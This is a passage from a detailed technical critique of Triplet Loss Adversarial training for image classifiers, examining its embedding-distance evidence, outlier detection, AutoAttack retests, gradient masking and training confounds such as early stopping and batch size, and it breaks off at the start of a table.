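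TLA has the highest r on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its lead varies a lot. On MNIST at 0.3, misclassified images are about 64% farther from the centre of the false class than that class's natural images with TLA, and about 27% farther with AT. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the limit used in training, the figures are only 9% and 5%. On Tiny ImageNet every r is below 1, so misclassified images are slightly closer to the centre than the natural images are. AT has the highest r there at 8/255, and TLA is ahead of ALP by 0.0002 at 25/255.

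Whether 9% farther out counts as the edge depends on how much the distances of natural images vary. If a class formed a Gaussian cloud with equal spread in all 640 dimensions of the CIFAR-10 embedding, those distances would vary by only about 3%, and an image 9% farther out would be a clear outlier. If the spread were confined to ten dimensions, they would vary by about 22%, and the same image would be unremarkable. The published averages don't show which case is closer, or whether most misclassified images are a little farther out or a few are very far out.

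A higher r can also come from a tighter false class. In the three-bird example, training might halve the birds' mean distance from one another, to 0.10, without changing the direction of their centre or of the attacked truck. The truck's mean distance to the birds would then fall only from 0.25 to about 0.22, so r would rise from 1.25 to about 2.2 even though the truck had not moved away. A tighter class may be just as useful for a defence that aims to make misclassified images easier to spot, because an image stands out more next to it. But a rise in r caused by tightening isn't evidence for Mao and colleagues' explanation that TLA pulls misclassified images away from the false class.

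Each model's r also includes only the images that model gets wrong, so the set of images differs between models. A more robust model correctly classifies some of the images that fool a weaker one. Removing those images would raise r if they were deep inside the false class for the weaker model, and could lower it if they were just past the boundary. Comparing the models on images that fool all of them would avoid the problem.

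On MNIST, these sets are small. TLA misclassifies about 3% of test images at the 0.3 limit, or roughly 30 for each digit. At 0.03, it probably misclassifies not many more than the 48 test images it gets wrong without any attack, so the value of 1.810 may mostly describe those 48. Because that value is almost the same as the 1.847 at 0.3, an outlying position may be typical of this network's mistakes with or without an attack.

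A larger attack does not have a consistent effect on r either. Mao and colleagues write that stronger attacks tend to shift embeddings more towards the false class, which should lower r. It falls for all three defences on Tiny ImageNet and for AT on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-10 it rises from 1.038 to 1.210 for ALP and from 1.093 to 1.390 for TLA. PGD's objective does not reward stopping among natural images of the false class, so a larger limit may let it push embeddings past them. The larger attack also fools the network on more images, including ones whose true class has little in common with the false class.

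The edge is therefore reasonably well supported on MNIST, though the evidence comes from few images. On CIFAR-10 the plots and ratios only suggest it, and on Tiny ImageNet the ratios count against it. Later work has not supplied the missing evidence. The counts of hard and semi-hard triplets in *Triple Down on Robustness* show only which of two distances is larger, not how large either one is.

### Nearest neighbours

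Mao and colleagues also classified each test image by a vote among its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space. This method uses the full embedding and, unlike the ratios, does not depend on how tightly each class is clustered.

| | MNIST, attacked | MNIST, natural | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, natural | Tiny ImageNet, attacked | Tiny ImageNet, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 93.01% | 98.68% | 47.46% | 87.06% | 20.20% | 36.6% |
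| ALP | 95.20% | 98.43% | 48.85% | 89.63% | 20.33% | 35.23% |
| TLA | 96.98% | 99.47% | 51.74% | 86.29% | 20.72% | 33.99% |

TLA performs best on attacked images in all three datasets, beating ALP by 1.78 points on MNIST, 2.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on Tiny ImageNet. On natural images it is best only on MNIST. On Tiny ImageNet it scores half a point higher than AT on attacked images but 2.6 points lower on natural ones.

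The vote is the best evidence that TLA puts more attacked images among natural images of their true class. In one example, the nearest neighbours of an attacked aeroplane were trucks in the AT model and aeroplanes in the TLA model. But TLA's gain in the vote is probably the same improvement as its gain in robust accuracy, measured in a different way. On CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, the three models' last layers classify between 45.7% and 51.6% of attacked images correctly, and the vote's accuracy is within two percentage points of the last layer's for each model.

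With TLA, the vote and the last layer each misclassify about 48% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. If these are largely the same images, most of the images that fool the network are still surrounded mainly by natural images of a wrong class, even if they lie at its edge.

### Rejecting outliers

If misclassified images do lie at the edge of the false class, a system could refuse to classify outliers and pass them to a person. Mao and colleagues tested this with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the embeddings of each class by one Gaussian distribution. For a new image, the detector works as follows:

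1. Compute the density of each class's Gaussian at the image's embedding.
2. Take the highest of these densities as the confidence score, and the class it belongs to as the image's class.
3. Reject the image if the score is below a threshold.

They fitted the mixture to equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, then tested it on 10,000 natural images and 10,000 adversarial ones made with a larger limit.

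| | Limit and PGD steps for fitting | Limit and PGD steps in the test | Largest AUC gain of TLA over the other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03, 40 steps | 0.3, 100 steps | 3.69 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 7 steps | 25/255, 20 steps | 6.45 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8/255, 7 steps | 25/255, 30 steps | 1.37 points |

TLA had the highest AUC on all three datasets. Its gain was smallest on Tiny ImageNet, where r is below 1 and the evidence of an advantage is weakest.

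The CIFAR-10 detection test favours TLA because it uses a perturbation limit of 25/255, about three times the limit in training. TLA's r exceeds AT's by 0.383 at that limit, but by only 0.040 at 8/255, so the detection gain at 8/255 could be much smaller than 6.45 points. The result does show that the mixture can work on stronger attacks than those it was fitted to. But detecting outliers doesn't require a triplet loss. Dong and colleagues' Gaussian test had already picked out most adversarial images on undefended ImageNet networks, though against a different attack.

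A more serious weakness is that the attacks ignored the detector. PGD raised the classifier's loss but did nothing to keep the embedding in a dense region. An attacker who knows about the detector would add its score to the objective and look for an image that fools the classifier and whose embedding has a high density under the false class's Gaussian. Sabour and colleagues' guide-image attack shows that this can be easy in an undefended network, since it placed altered images among the guide's neighbours. TLA may make it harder, but Mao and colleagues did not test that.

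### Detection against an attacker who knows the detector

Many published detectors have the same gap in their tests. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to check whether their results are plausible. It calls a detector robust on a natural image x if the detector accepts x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within a distance ε of x. One can convert any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust up to a distance of ε/2.

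Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The classifier runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector accepts it, returns the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The label must also be right, because any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector never accepts a wrongly labelled image within that distance. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

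The search is far too slow to run on a real network, so the construction is not a practical defence. It also does not prove that robust detection is impossible. But Tramèr argues that the best robust classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computing power, so a detector is suspect if it implies a classifier much better than any existing one. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied such a classifier.

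One of these detectors, published by Lee and colleagues in 2018, also fits Gaussians to the features of each class. Its reported results on CIFAR-10 amount to at least 81% robust accuracy with rejection allowed, at a perturbation limit of 20/255. By the construction above, they imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, where the best real classifier that Tramèr tested scored 59%. Such figures arise mainly because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

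The same check can't be run on TLA's detector. Tramèr points out that an AUC alone gives no useful bound on robust accuracy, because you can't tell from it how many natural images the detector rejects and how many attacks it misses at any one threshold. A detector robust at 25/255 would imply a classifier equally robust at 12.5/255, but TLA itself classifies only about half of attacked images correctly at 8/255. So the AUC gains are believable for ordinary PGD, but there is little reason to expect them to hold against an attacker who targets the detector.

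Recent detectors have been tested against such attackers, with modest results. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep an ordinary classifier and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. They train the verifier on images that fool the classifier, mislead the current verifier and have internal activations resembling those of the false class. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the class the classifier chose.

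On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier reached an AUC of about 79% against attacks aimed at both networks. At a threshold that rejected about 5.6% of natural images, 57% of the successful attacks on the classifier also got past the verifier. When the attack limited the total size of the change (the ℓ₂ norm) instead of the change to each pixel value, 96% got past. The verifier still did substantially better than simpler detectors, including one that, like a Gaussian density, measures an image's distance from the class mean in the embedding space. Most of the verifier's advantage came from training on attacks against itself, which makes it close to a second adversarially trained classifier.

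## Robust accuracy, as first reported and under stronger attacks

Mao and colleagues' main claim for TLA is that a network trained with it classifies more attacked images correctly than one trained with AT or ALP. They tested this with eight attacks per dataset, all untargeted, so any wrong class counted as a success for the attacker. Seven used the tested network's gradients, and the eighth transferred adversarial images from another network.

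The test they treat as the strongest runs PGD on each image from 20 random starting points and counts the image as robust only if every run fails. It uses the same perturbation limits as training, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset and PGD steps | Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 steps | AT | 99.24% | 93.87% |
| | ALP | 98.91% | 94.93% |
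| | TLA | 99.52% | 96.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 steps | AT | 87.14% | 45.21% |
| | ALP | 89.79% | 45.98% |
| | TLA | 86.21% | 50.03% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 steps | AT | 44.77% | 19.25% |
| | ALP | 41.53% | 19.76% |
| | TLA | 40.89% | 20.47% |

TLA has the highest robust accuracy on all three datasets, but its effect on natural accuracy varies. On MNIST, natural accuracy rises too. On CIFAR-10, TLA gains 4.82 points over AT under attack and loses 0.93 on natural images. On Tiny ImageNet, it gains only 1.22 points under attack and loses 3.88 on natural images, which is a poor trade-off unless attacks are common.

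On CIFAR-10, ALP is 4.05 points less robust than TLA but 3.58 points more accurate on natural images, so which is better depends on how much robustness matters relative to natural accuracy.

### Which baseline the headline gains refer to

The abstract gives an improvement of "up to 4%", and the paper later gives 4.12 points over ALP and 4.82 over AT on CIFAR-10. These two figures come from different attacks, as a comparison by attack shows:

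| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AT | ALP | TLA | TLA's lead over AT | TLA's lead over ALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1 step | 55.63% | 60.29% | 58.88% | 3.25 | −1.41 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 49.79% | 51.89% | 53.87% | 4.08 | 1.98 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.72% | 48.50% | 51.59% | 5.87 | 3.09 |
| PGD, 20 steps, 20 restarts | 45.21% | 45.98% | 50.03% | 4.82 | 4.05 |
| MIM, 40 steps | 45.16% | 45.97% | 50.09% | 4.93 | 4.12 |

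MIM is an iterative attack with momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. Mao and colleagues attribute the 4.12 points to PGD with 20 restarts, but the figure matches the MIM row, an error of only 0.07 points. The difference in baselines matters more. The abstract's 4% is a lead over ALP, the stronger baseline under these attacks, while 4.82 is a lead over plain AT.

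ALP beats TLA under FGSM but trails it by more with each stronger version of PGD. Raising the number of PGD starting points from one to 20 lowers robust accuracy by 2.52 points for ALP, 1.56 for TLA and 0.51 for AT. A single PGD run therefore misses more adversarial images for ALP than for the other two, which fits the bumpy loss surface that Engstrom and colleagues found in the released ALP model. It also misses more for TLA than for AT, so single-start results slightly overstate TLA's robustness relative to AT's.

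### Other networks

One NeurIPS reviewer of Mao and colleagues' paper objected that the experiments used only one kind of network. The published version adds a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Training | Natural accuracy | PGD, one start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (100 steps) | AT | 96.43% | 58.10% |
| | ALP | 95.56% | 64.13% |
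| | TLA | 97.15% | 65.88% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 (20 steps) | AT | 67.60% | 34.83% |
| | ALP | 66.18% | 35.32% |
| | TLA | 67.48% | 35.38% |

Mao and colleagues summarise these experiments as gains of up to 4.27 points on MNIST and 0.55 on CIFAR-10, but the two figures use different baselines. The first is TLA's lead over ALP under the C&W attack, and the second is its lead over AT under PGD. On the small CIFAR-10 network under PGD, TLA leads ALP by 0.06 points, or six test images.

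On the fully connected network, TLA beats AT by 7.78 points, but ALP achieves most of the same gain. On the small convolutional network, TLA gains hardly anything over AT. That network may lack the capacity to benefit, since Mądry and colleagues had found that adversarial training needs large networks. None of these tests used restarts, and the main CIFAR-10 results suggest that restarts would lower the accuracy of TLA and ALP more than that of AT. The CIFAR-10 gain of four to five points comes from one architecture.

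### Attacks of a kind not used in training

Another reviewer asked why the tests covered only ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel value. The published paper adds ℓ₀ attacks, which limit how many pixels may change but not by how much, and ℓ₂ attacks, which limit the total size of the change, computed as the square root of the sum of squares. The networks had trained only on ℓ∞ attacks.

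| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AT | ALP | TLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA (ℓ₀) | 40.4% | 36.9% | 48.6% |
| PGD (ℓ₂), 10 steps | 36.8% | 38.6% | 41.1% |
| C&W (ℓ₂), 10 steps | 50.0% | 51.2% | 53.5% |
| DeepFool (ℓ₂), 2 steps | 67.7% | 43.5% | 80.8% |

The paper's largest gain over AT, 13.1 points under DeepFool, is the least informative number in the table. DeepFool treats the class boundaries near an image as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Mao and colleagues stopped it after two steps. If the real boundary curves away from the flat approximation, two steps may end just short of it, and the image counts as robust even though a third step would have crossed. The attack lowers TLA's accuracy by only 5.4 points, to 80.8%, and an attack that weak provides little evidence about whether adversarial images exist.

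JSMA changes the few pixels that most affect the model's class scores. It is slow, so the CIFAR-10 test covered only 1,000 images, which gives each accuracy figure a sampling error of about 1.6 points. TLA's 8.2-point lead over AT is well above that error.

The ℓ₂ results are hard to interpret because the paper gives the limit as 32. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, that limit allows a change of only about 0.6 per value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 8 in training. Yet PGD within this limit cut AT's accuracy to 36.8%, lower than any ℓ∞ attack did, which is surprising for so small a change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead, a limit of 32 is enough to turn any image uniformly grey, and the scores would reflect only how far an attack gets in ten steps.

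On MNIST the three defences barely differ. All score between 96% and 99.4% under the four attacks, and TLA never leads the better baseline by more than 0.77 points. These tests, mainly those with JSMA, give some evidence that TLA's advantage carries over to other kinds of image change, but little evidence of how large that advantage is.

### The retest with AutoAttack

Croce and Hein obtained the weights of the CIFAR-10 network from Mao and colleagues and ran AutoAttack on the full test set. They also tested the public AT model of Mądry and colleagues. Both models are wide residual networks with the same layout, and the perturbation limit was again 8/255.

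| Attack | AT | TLA | TLA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 restarts, as first reported with TLA | 45.21% | 50.03% | 4.82 |
| Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss | 44.75% | 49.65% | 4.90 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 44.28% | 47.44% | 3.16 |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75% | 47.91% | 3.16 |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 56.98% | 3.88 |
| All four together (AutoAttack) | 44.04% | 47.41% | 3.37 |

TLA's robust accuracy falls by 2.62 points, from 50.03% to 47.41%, and its lead over AT shrinks from 4.82 to 3.37 points. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error on each score is about half a point, so the choice of test images does not explain the remaining lead. Random variation in training could still explain some of it, because the comparison uses only one network of each kind.

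This comparison assumes that the AT model in the retest is the same one that Mao and colleagues used as their baseline. The evidence is strong but circumstantial. Both have a natural accuracy of 87.14%. In addition, the leaderboard of the *cifar10 challenge* (2017), a public contest in which Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their network, lists 45.21% for 20-step PGD with ten restarts. The TLA paper reports the same figure for its AT baseline, though with 20 restarts.

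Two details suggest that the baseline was not the public model. The leaderboard's figure for 20-step PGD without restarts is 47.04%, while Mao and colleagues report 45.72%, and their appendix describes training all the CIFAR-10 models themselves. Different attack settings could explain the gap between the PGD figures, and it would be quite a coincidence for two separately trained networks to agree on both of the other numbers. If the baseline was the public model, AT and TLA were not trained side by side, and some of TLA's lead may come from differences in the training runs.

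AT's drop in the retest also depends on which starting figure is used. Measured from the 45.21% with restarts, AT lost only 1.17 points, compared with TLA's 2.62. Croce and Hein instead list 47.04% as AT's reported accuracy, which makes its drop 3.00 points and makes TLA's lead appear to grow from 2.99 points to 3.37. However, the 47.04% comes from PGD with one start, while TLA's reported 50.03% comes from PGD with 20 starts.

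### Where the lost accuracy went

Croce and Hein also ran each attack in several variants, so the 2.62 points can be traced step by step. The sequence below starts with the accuracies in the TLA paper, followed by untargeted Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss with 100 steps and five restarts, then the targeted version, then the full AutoAttack.

| Change of attack | AT loses | TLA loses |
|---|---|---|
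| From ordinary PGD to Auto-PGD, same loss | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| From untargeted to targeted Auto-PGD | 0.28 | 1.95 |
| Adding the other attacks in AutoAttack | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.17 | 2.62 |

A better search on the same loss lowers both networks' accuracy equally. Stronger attacks lower TLA's accuracy more than the other network's, and nearly all of that difference comes from targeting each wrong class in turn.

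Aiming at a particular class can help an attack succeed. Suppose a network's score for "truck" exceeds its score for "car" by 2 and its score for "bird" by 3. Within the perturbation limit, the attacker could reduce the lead over "car" by at most 1.8, but the lead over "bird" by 3.2. An untargeted attack may push the image towards "car", because its score is closer, and narrowly fail to change the classification, while an attack aimed at "bird" would succeed.

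Targeted Auto-PGD adds a target and uses a different loss, but the new loss is not responsible for the drop in accuracy. The untargeted version of that loss, again with five restarts, left TLA at 50.33%, so it fooled fewer images than cross-entropy had. Adding targets then lowered accuracy by 2.89 points for TLA and 1.75 for AT. Some of that drop may come from extra computation, because the targeted attack makes nine runs per image instead of five.

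Mao and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks because Engstrom and colleagues had advised that robustness to targeted attacks alone is a weaker property. This is correct if the attacker must reach one particular class, which is harder than reaching any wrong class. But an attacker who tries nine targets and needs only one success does not face that added difficulty.

TLA's training may explain why targeted attacks lower its accuracy more. Its training images come from an untargeted cross-entropy attack, and the triplet loss then pushes each one away from the nearest image of another class. That could protect an image best in the direction this attack tends to take, and leave boundaries with other classes closer than they seem. Counting how often the targeted attack reaches each class on images where the untargeted attack failed would test this without a new model.

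### Gradient masking

A drop of 2.62 points is small for this retest, in which several defences lost more than 20 points. The size of the drop matters because a defence can mask gradients, as thermometer encoding does. Masking deprives the attacker of useful gradients but doesn't remove the adversarial images, so the measured accuracy falls sharply once a different attack finds them.

Feature scattering, a 2019 defence, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.6% on CIFAR-10, which Croce and Hein reduced to 36.64% with stronger attacks. PGD was also more effective against it with a step size of 2ε than with smaller steps. A single step of 2ε can move a pixel value across the whole allowed range, so the attack is close to a random search loosely guided by the gradient. It should do worse than an attack with smaller steps, unless the gradients are misleading.

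| | Feature scattering | TLA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, step ε/10 | 67.38% | 49.71% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, step ε/4 | 66.79% | 49.59% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, step 2ε | 57.31% | 50.69% |
| Untargeted Auto-PGD on score ratios | 48.96% | 50.33% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD on score ratios | 37.29% | 47.44% |

Against feature scattering, the crude search is the strongest attack by nearly ten points, and the result depends heavily on the choice of loss and target. Against TLA it is the weakest, and all five figures lie within about three points of each other. TLA also passes the checks for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. Many-step attacks beat the single-step FGSM, and attacks with full access to the network beat transferred ones. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so is unaffected by masking, fooled the network on fewer images than the gradient attacks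 did.

As a further check, Mao and colleagues plot how the loss changes as they perturb an image in two random directions. On Tiny ImageNet, the surface for TLA looks slightly smoother than for AT or ALP. But the plots cover three images, and an attacker doesn't choose directions at random, so the plots add little to the attack results.

The evidence that TLA is really robust is therefore good on CIFAR-10 but weaker on MNIST, where Croce and Hein did not test it. They tested nine other MNIST models, and Square Attack, which is gradient-free, was the strongest attack or tied for strongest on all of them. Gradient attacks had already reduced one model's accuracy to zero. On the other eight, Square Attack pushed accuracy between 0.6 and 5.6 points below the best gradient attack. TLA's MNIST leads of 1.86 points over ALP and 2.92 over AT were measured with gradient attacks and transferred images.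 A gradient-free attack could easily shrink these leads, or widen them if the baselines suffer more.

### Missing baselines and later attacks

A NeurIPS reviewer also thought AT and ALP were too few baselines. TRADES was the obvious one to add, but Mao and colleagues treat it as concurrent work and suggest combining it with TLA. In the retest, the public TRADES model scored 53.08% under AutoAttack, 5.67 points higher than TLA, though its natural accuracy was 1.29 points lower. Its perturbation limit was 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314), a difference too small to explain the gap. TLA improved on the 2017 baseline, but by 2020 it was not the most robust option available.

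AutoAttack can miss adversarial images. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stronger automatic attack. It starts with random directions in the space of class scores, records which ones led to successful attacks on a given model, and favours those in later restarts. It also stops working on the images that look hardest to make adversarial and uses the saved steps on the rest. On nearly 50 models, it lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack in every case, though by only 0.1 points on average, with about a tenth of the steps.

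Liu and colleagues' main results do not include TLA or the AT model of Mądry and colleagues. The closest matches are two other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, which had robust accuracies of 49.21% and 44.83% under AutoAttack. The new attack lowered these by 0.05 and 0.06 percentage points. If TLA behaves similarly, its robust accuracy of 47.41% would barely change.

An attack designed specifically for TLA might lower its accuracy further, for example by moving an image's embedding towards those of natural images from a false class, using the same distance as the triplet loss. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts results from attacks tailored to one model as a complement.

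The retest evaluated a finished network, so it does not show whether repeating the training would produce an equally good one. The closest evidence is the ATN model of Joos and colleagues, which gained 1.88 points over AT under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Both ATN's different choice of triplets and the more closely matched baseline could explain why this gain is smaller.

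## How much of the gain is due to the triplet loss

TLA's 3.37-point lead over AT in the AutoAttack retest may not be due entirely to the triplet loss. The two networks probably also differed in training length, batch size and some smaller settings, any of which could have produced part of the lead.

### Robust overfitting

Training an image classifier for longer rarely hurts in ordinary training, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does in adversarial training. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a wide residual network, using ten-step PGD for both training and testing. They trained for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150.

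Robust accuracy on the test images jumped right after the first cut, peaked at 56.8%, and then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On the training images it kept rising, so the training results gave no warning. Natural accuracy gave none either, since it rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end of training |
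|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The remedy is early stopping, keeping the weights from the best epoch instead of the last one. Choosing that epoch by its test score is a mild form of cheating, but it seems to matter little here. On a smaller network, Rice and colleagues reached 53.1% when they chose the epoch using 1,000 images set aside from the training set, compared with 53.3% when they used the test images.

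With early stopping, plain AT scored 57.7% under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, while the best reported TRADES result was 56.6%. TRADES also overfitted, ending at 49.4% when training ran to completion. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping can match virtually all the recent algorithmic improvements on AT, but they did not test TLA.

Under AutoAttack, their early-stopped AT network scored 53.42%, six points more than TLA's 47.41%. We can't attribute all of that gap to early stopping, because although both networks have 34 layers, Rice and colleagues' is twice as wide, which gives it roughly four times as many weights. In their experiments, wider networks reached higher peaks. The public TRADES model, which has TLA's width, scored 53.08%, so the tie between AT and TRADES under PGD may not hold under AutoAttack for networks of equal size.

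The network that peaked at 56.8% is a better comparison because it is as wide as TLA's and has only 28 layers. TLA scored 53.87% under seven-step PGD, which should be an easier test than ten steps, and 51.59% under 20 steps. Different implementations of PGD could explain some of the gap, but plain AT stopped at the right epoch looks more robust than TLA as Mao and colleagues trained it.

### When TLA stopped training

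On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues used batches of 50, so one epoch of the 50,000 training images took 1,000 steps. They cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at step 50,000 and stopped at step 55,000. TLA trained for only five epochs after the cut, close to where robust accuracy peaks in Rice and colleagues' curves.

Whether this gave TLA an advantage depends on which AT model it was compared with. The appendix of the TLA paper says that all the CIFAR-10 models trained with batches of 50 and followed Mądry and colleagues' schedule. If that includes the AT baseline, both networks stopped equally early. But the baseline may have been Mądry and colleagues' public model. Rice and colleagues attribute a much longer schedule to Mądry and colleagues:

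| | TLA | AT as repeated by Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 50 | 128 |
| First cut in learning rate | epoch 50 | epoch 100 |
| Second cut | none | epoch 150 |
| End of training | epoch 55 | epoch 200 |
| Epochs after the first cut | 5 | 100 |

If the public model was trained to the end of the longer schedule, the comparison was between a TLA network near its peak and an AT network far past its peak. The public model's 47.04% accuracy under 20-step PGD is consistent with this, since it is close to the 48.6% at the end of Rice and colleagues' run and well below the 56.8% peak. Early stopping could then account for TLA's whole lead. This is an inference from the published schedules and scores, and none of the papers reports it.

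TLA's score counts against the inference. With the full benefit of early stopping, TLA should have reached about 57% under PGD even without a triplet loss, but it reached 51.59%, so something else in the recipe must have lowered its score. The early cut in the learning rate probably does not fully explain the shortfall, because when Rice and colleagues moved the cut from epoch 100 to epoch 60 on a smaller network, the peak fell by only 0.7 points.

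Mao and colleagues' other models provide better evidence for the triplet loss. Their version of TLA with random negatives presumably had the same schedule, noise, norm term and additional images. If these produced TLA's lead over AT, that version should also have beaten AT clearly, but it barely did so under PGD with 20 restarts. The control is imperfect because its natural accuracy was five points below TLA's, so random negatives may have damaged the training enough to hide a benefit from the other changes.

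ALP is another useful comparison. Mao and colleagues wrote and trained their own version for CIFAR-10 because ALP's creators had not released one. If they followed the schedule in their appendix, ALP had the same early stop as TLA, and TLA still beat it by about four points. Training AT and TLA side by side, saving both after every epoch and comparing their best epochs would show how much of the gain is due to the triplet loss.

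### Other differences between TLA and AT

In each CIFAR-10 step, AT updates the weights on 50 adversarial images. TLA uses the same number, plus 100 positives and 50 negatives, so it computes its loss on four times as many images. The additional images come from the same training set and are not used in the cross-entropy loss. They can help only through the triplet and norm terms, so counting them as part of the method is reasonable. However, they also mean that TLA gets more training than AT in the same number of steps.

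The noise on the natural images and the penalty on long embeddings are easier to separate from the triplet loss. One could measure their effect by keeping both and setting the triplet weight to zero, but Mao and colleagues' zero-weight MNIST model was probably just the AT baseline. Neither the noise nor the penalty looks large enough to add several points, though this is a guess based on the size of the norm term and how much weaker random noise is than an attack.

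The MNIST comparison is otherwise well matched. Mao and colleagues gave AT and ALP the same improvements as TLA: batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, and label smoothing, which trains it to be slightly less than fully confident. They note that this made both baselines stronger than in the original papers. TLA also trained for 200 epochs on MNIST, so its gain there is unlikely to come from a lucky stop shortly after a cut in the learning rate.

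It is hard to credit the triplet loss with any of the gain on Tiny ImageNet, because TLA started from an AT network that had already trained for 150 epochs. Rice and colleagues ran the missing control on the full ImageNet dataset by continuing adversarial training on a public AT network with no new loss term. Robust accuracy rose from 33.6% to 37.3% at its best point, before overfitting lowered it. That 3.7-point rise is three times TLA's 1.22-point lead on Tiny ImageNet. The ImageNet curves were noisy, which makes a high best point easier to find, but they show that more training alone could have produced a lead as large as TLA's. Continuing the AT model for as many steps as TLA would have tested this.

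### How much ordinary settings matter

Routine training choices can produce a lead of three points. Rice and colleagues varied only the learning rate on a small CIFAR-10 network and took the best epoch each time. Robust accuracy ranged from 49.0%, when the rate was cut from 0.5 to 0.01, to 54.0%, when it was cut from 0.1 to 0.006.

Batch size also matters. Pang and colleagues tried batch sizes from 64 to 512 on CIFAR-10 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) and found 128 best, according to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). TLA's batches of 50 were below that range. In experiments that also used computer-generated images, Wang and colleagues gained 1.60 points under AutoAttack by raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048. In a separate test, they gained 0.52 points by adding label smoothing.

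The same defence can also score very differently when different researchers train it. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a 2020 method that disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, scores 56.17% under AutoAttack in Wang and colleagues' list. When Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained it themselves on the same type of network for *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, it scored 53.90%. The 2.27-point difference is two-thirds as large as TLA's lead over AT.

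Luo and colleagues also trained eight methods on CIFAR-10 using the same schedule and network. The six methods from other groups, published between 2020 and 2024, scored between 50.67% and 52.17% under AutoAttack. Their own two methods scored highest, at 53.10% and 54.56%. Using the same schedule doesn't guarantee that the methods were tuned equally carefully, and the developers of a method usually know best how to set it up. The comparison leaves out plain AT, so it can't show how much any of the eight methods adds to plain AT.

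### What a fair test would hold fixed

Isolating the effect of the triplet loss would require comparing adversarial training and the triplet model with the same network, training images, attack, number of epochs and rule for choosing the final weights. Any noise or norm penalty should apply to both. The learning rate and other settings should be tuned with equal effort for each method, and several training runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

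Joos and colleagues come much closer to this than Mao and colleagues. They trained all their models for the same number of epochs and kept the most robust epoch of each. They formed triplets from the images already in the batch, so the triplet models were not trained on extra images. The CIFAR-10 gains of 1.88 and 3.17 points therefore persist with early stopping, which is the best evidence that the triplet loss itself contributes to the gain.

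The larger gain is unlikely to be luck. Wang and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 configuration five times, and its AutoAttack score had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. Their results may vary less between runs than most, since they average the weights over training and use a million generated images, but a three-point gain is still far larger than that variation. Tuning is a more serious concern, because the triplet term counted heavily in the total loss and so may have made the weight updates larger. A different learning rate might have given plain AT some of the same benefit.

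The baseline was also weak. Joos and colleagues' AT scored 44.31% at its best epoch, about nine points below Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network. Network size may explain part of the gap, as may the equal weight that Joos and colleagues' AT gave to natural images. When they added triplets to TRADES, a stronger starting point, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell. These results suggest that a triplet loss can add two or three points to a weak form of adversarial training and may add nothing to a strong one. Adding a triplet loss to early-stopped AT with well-chosen settings would test this.

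### Generated data, larger networks and longer training

Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 since TLA has not needed a new loss. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used the TRADES loss from 2019 to reach 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, then the highest score on the RobustBench leaderboard. Their main addition was training images generated by a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into pictures. The model had learned only from CIFAR-10's training images, so no new photographs were used.

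Their experiments can be arranged in order of increasing scale:

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Batch size | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
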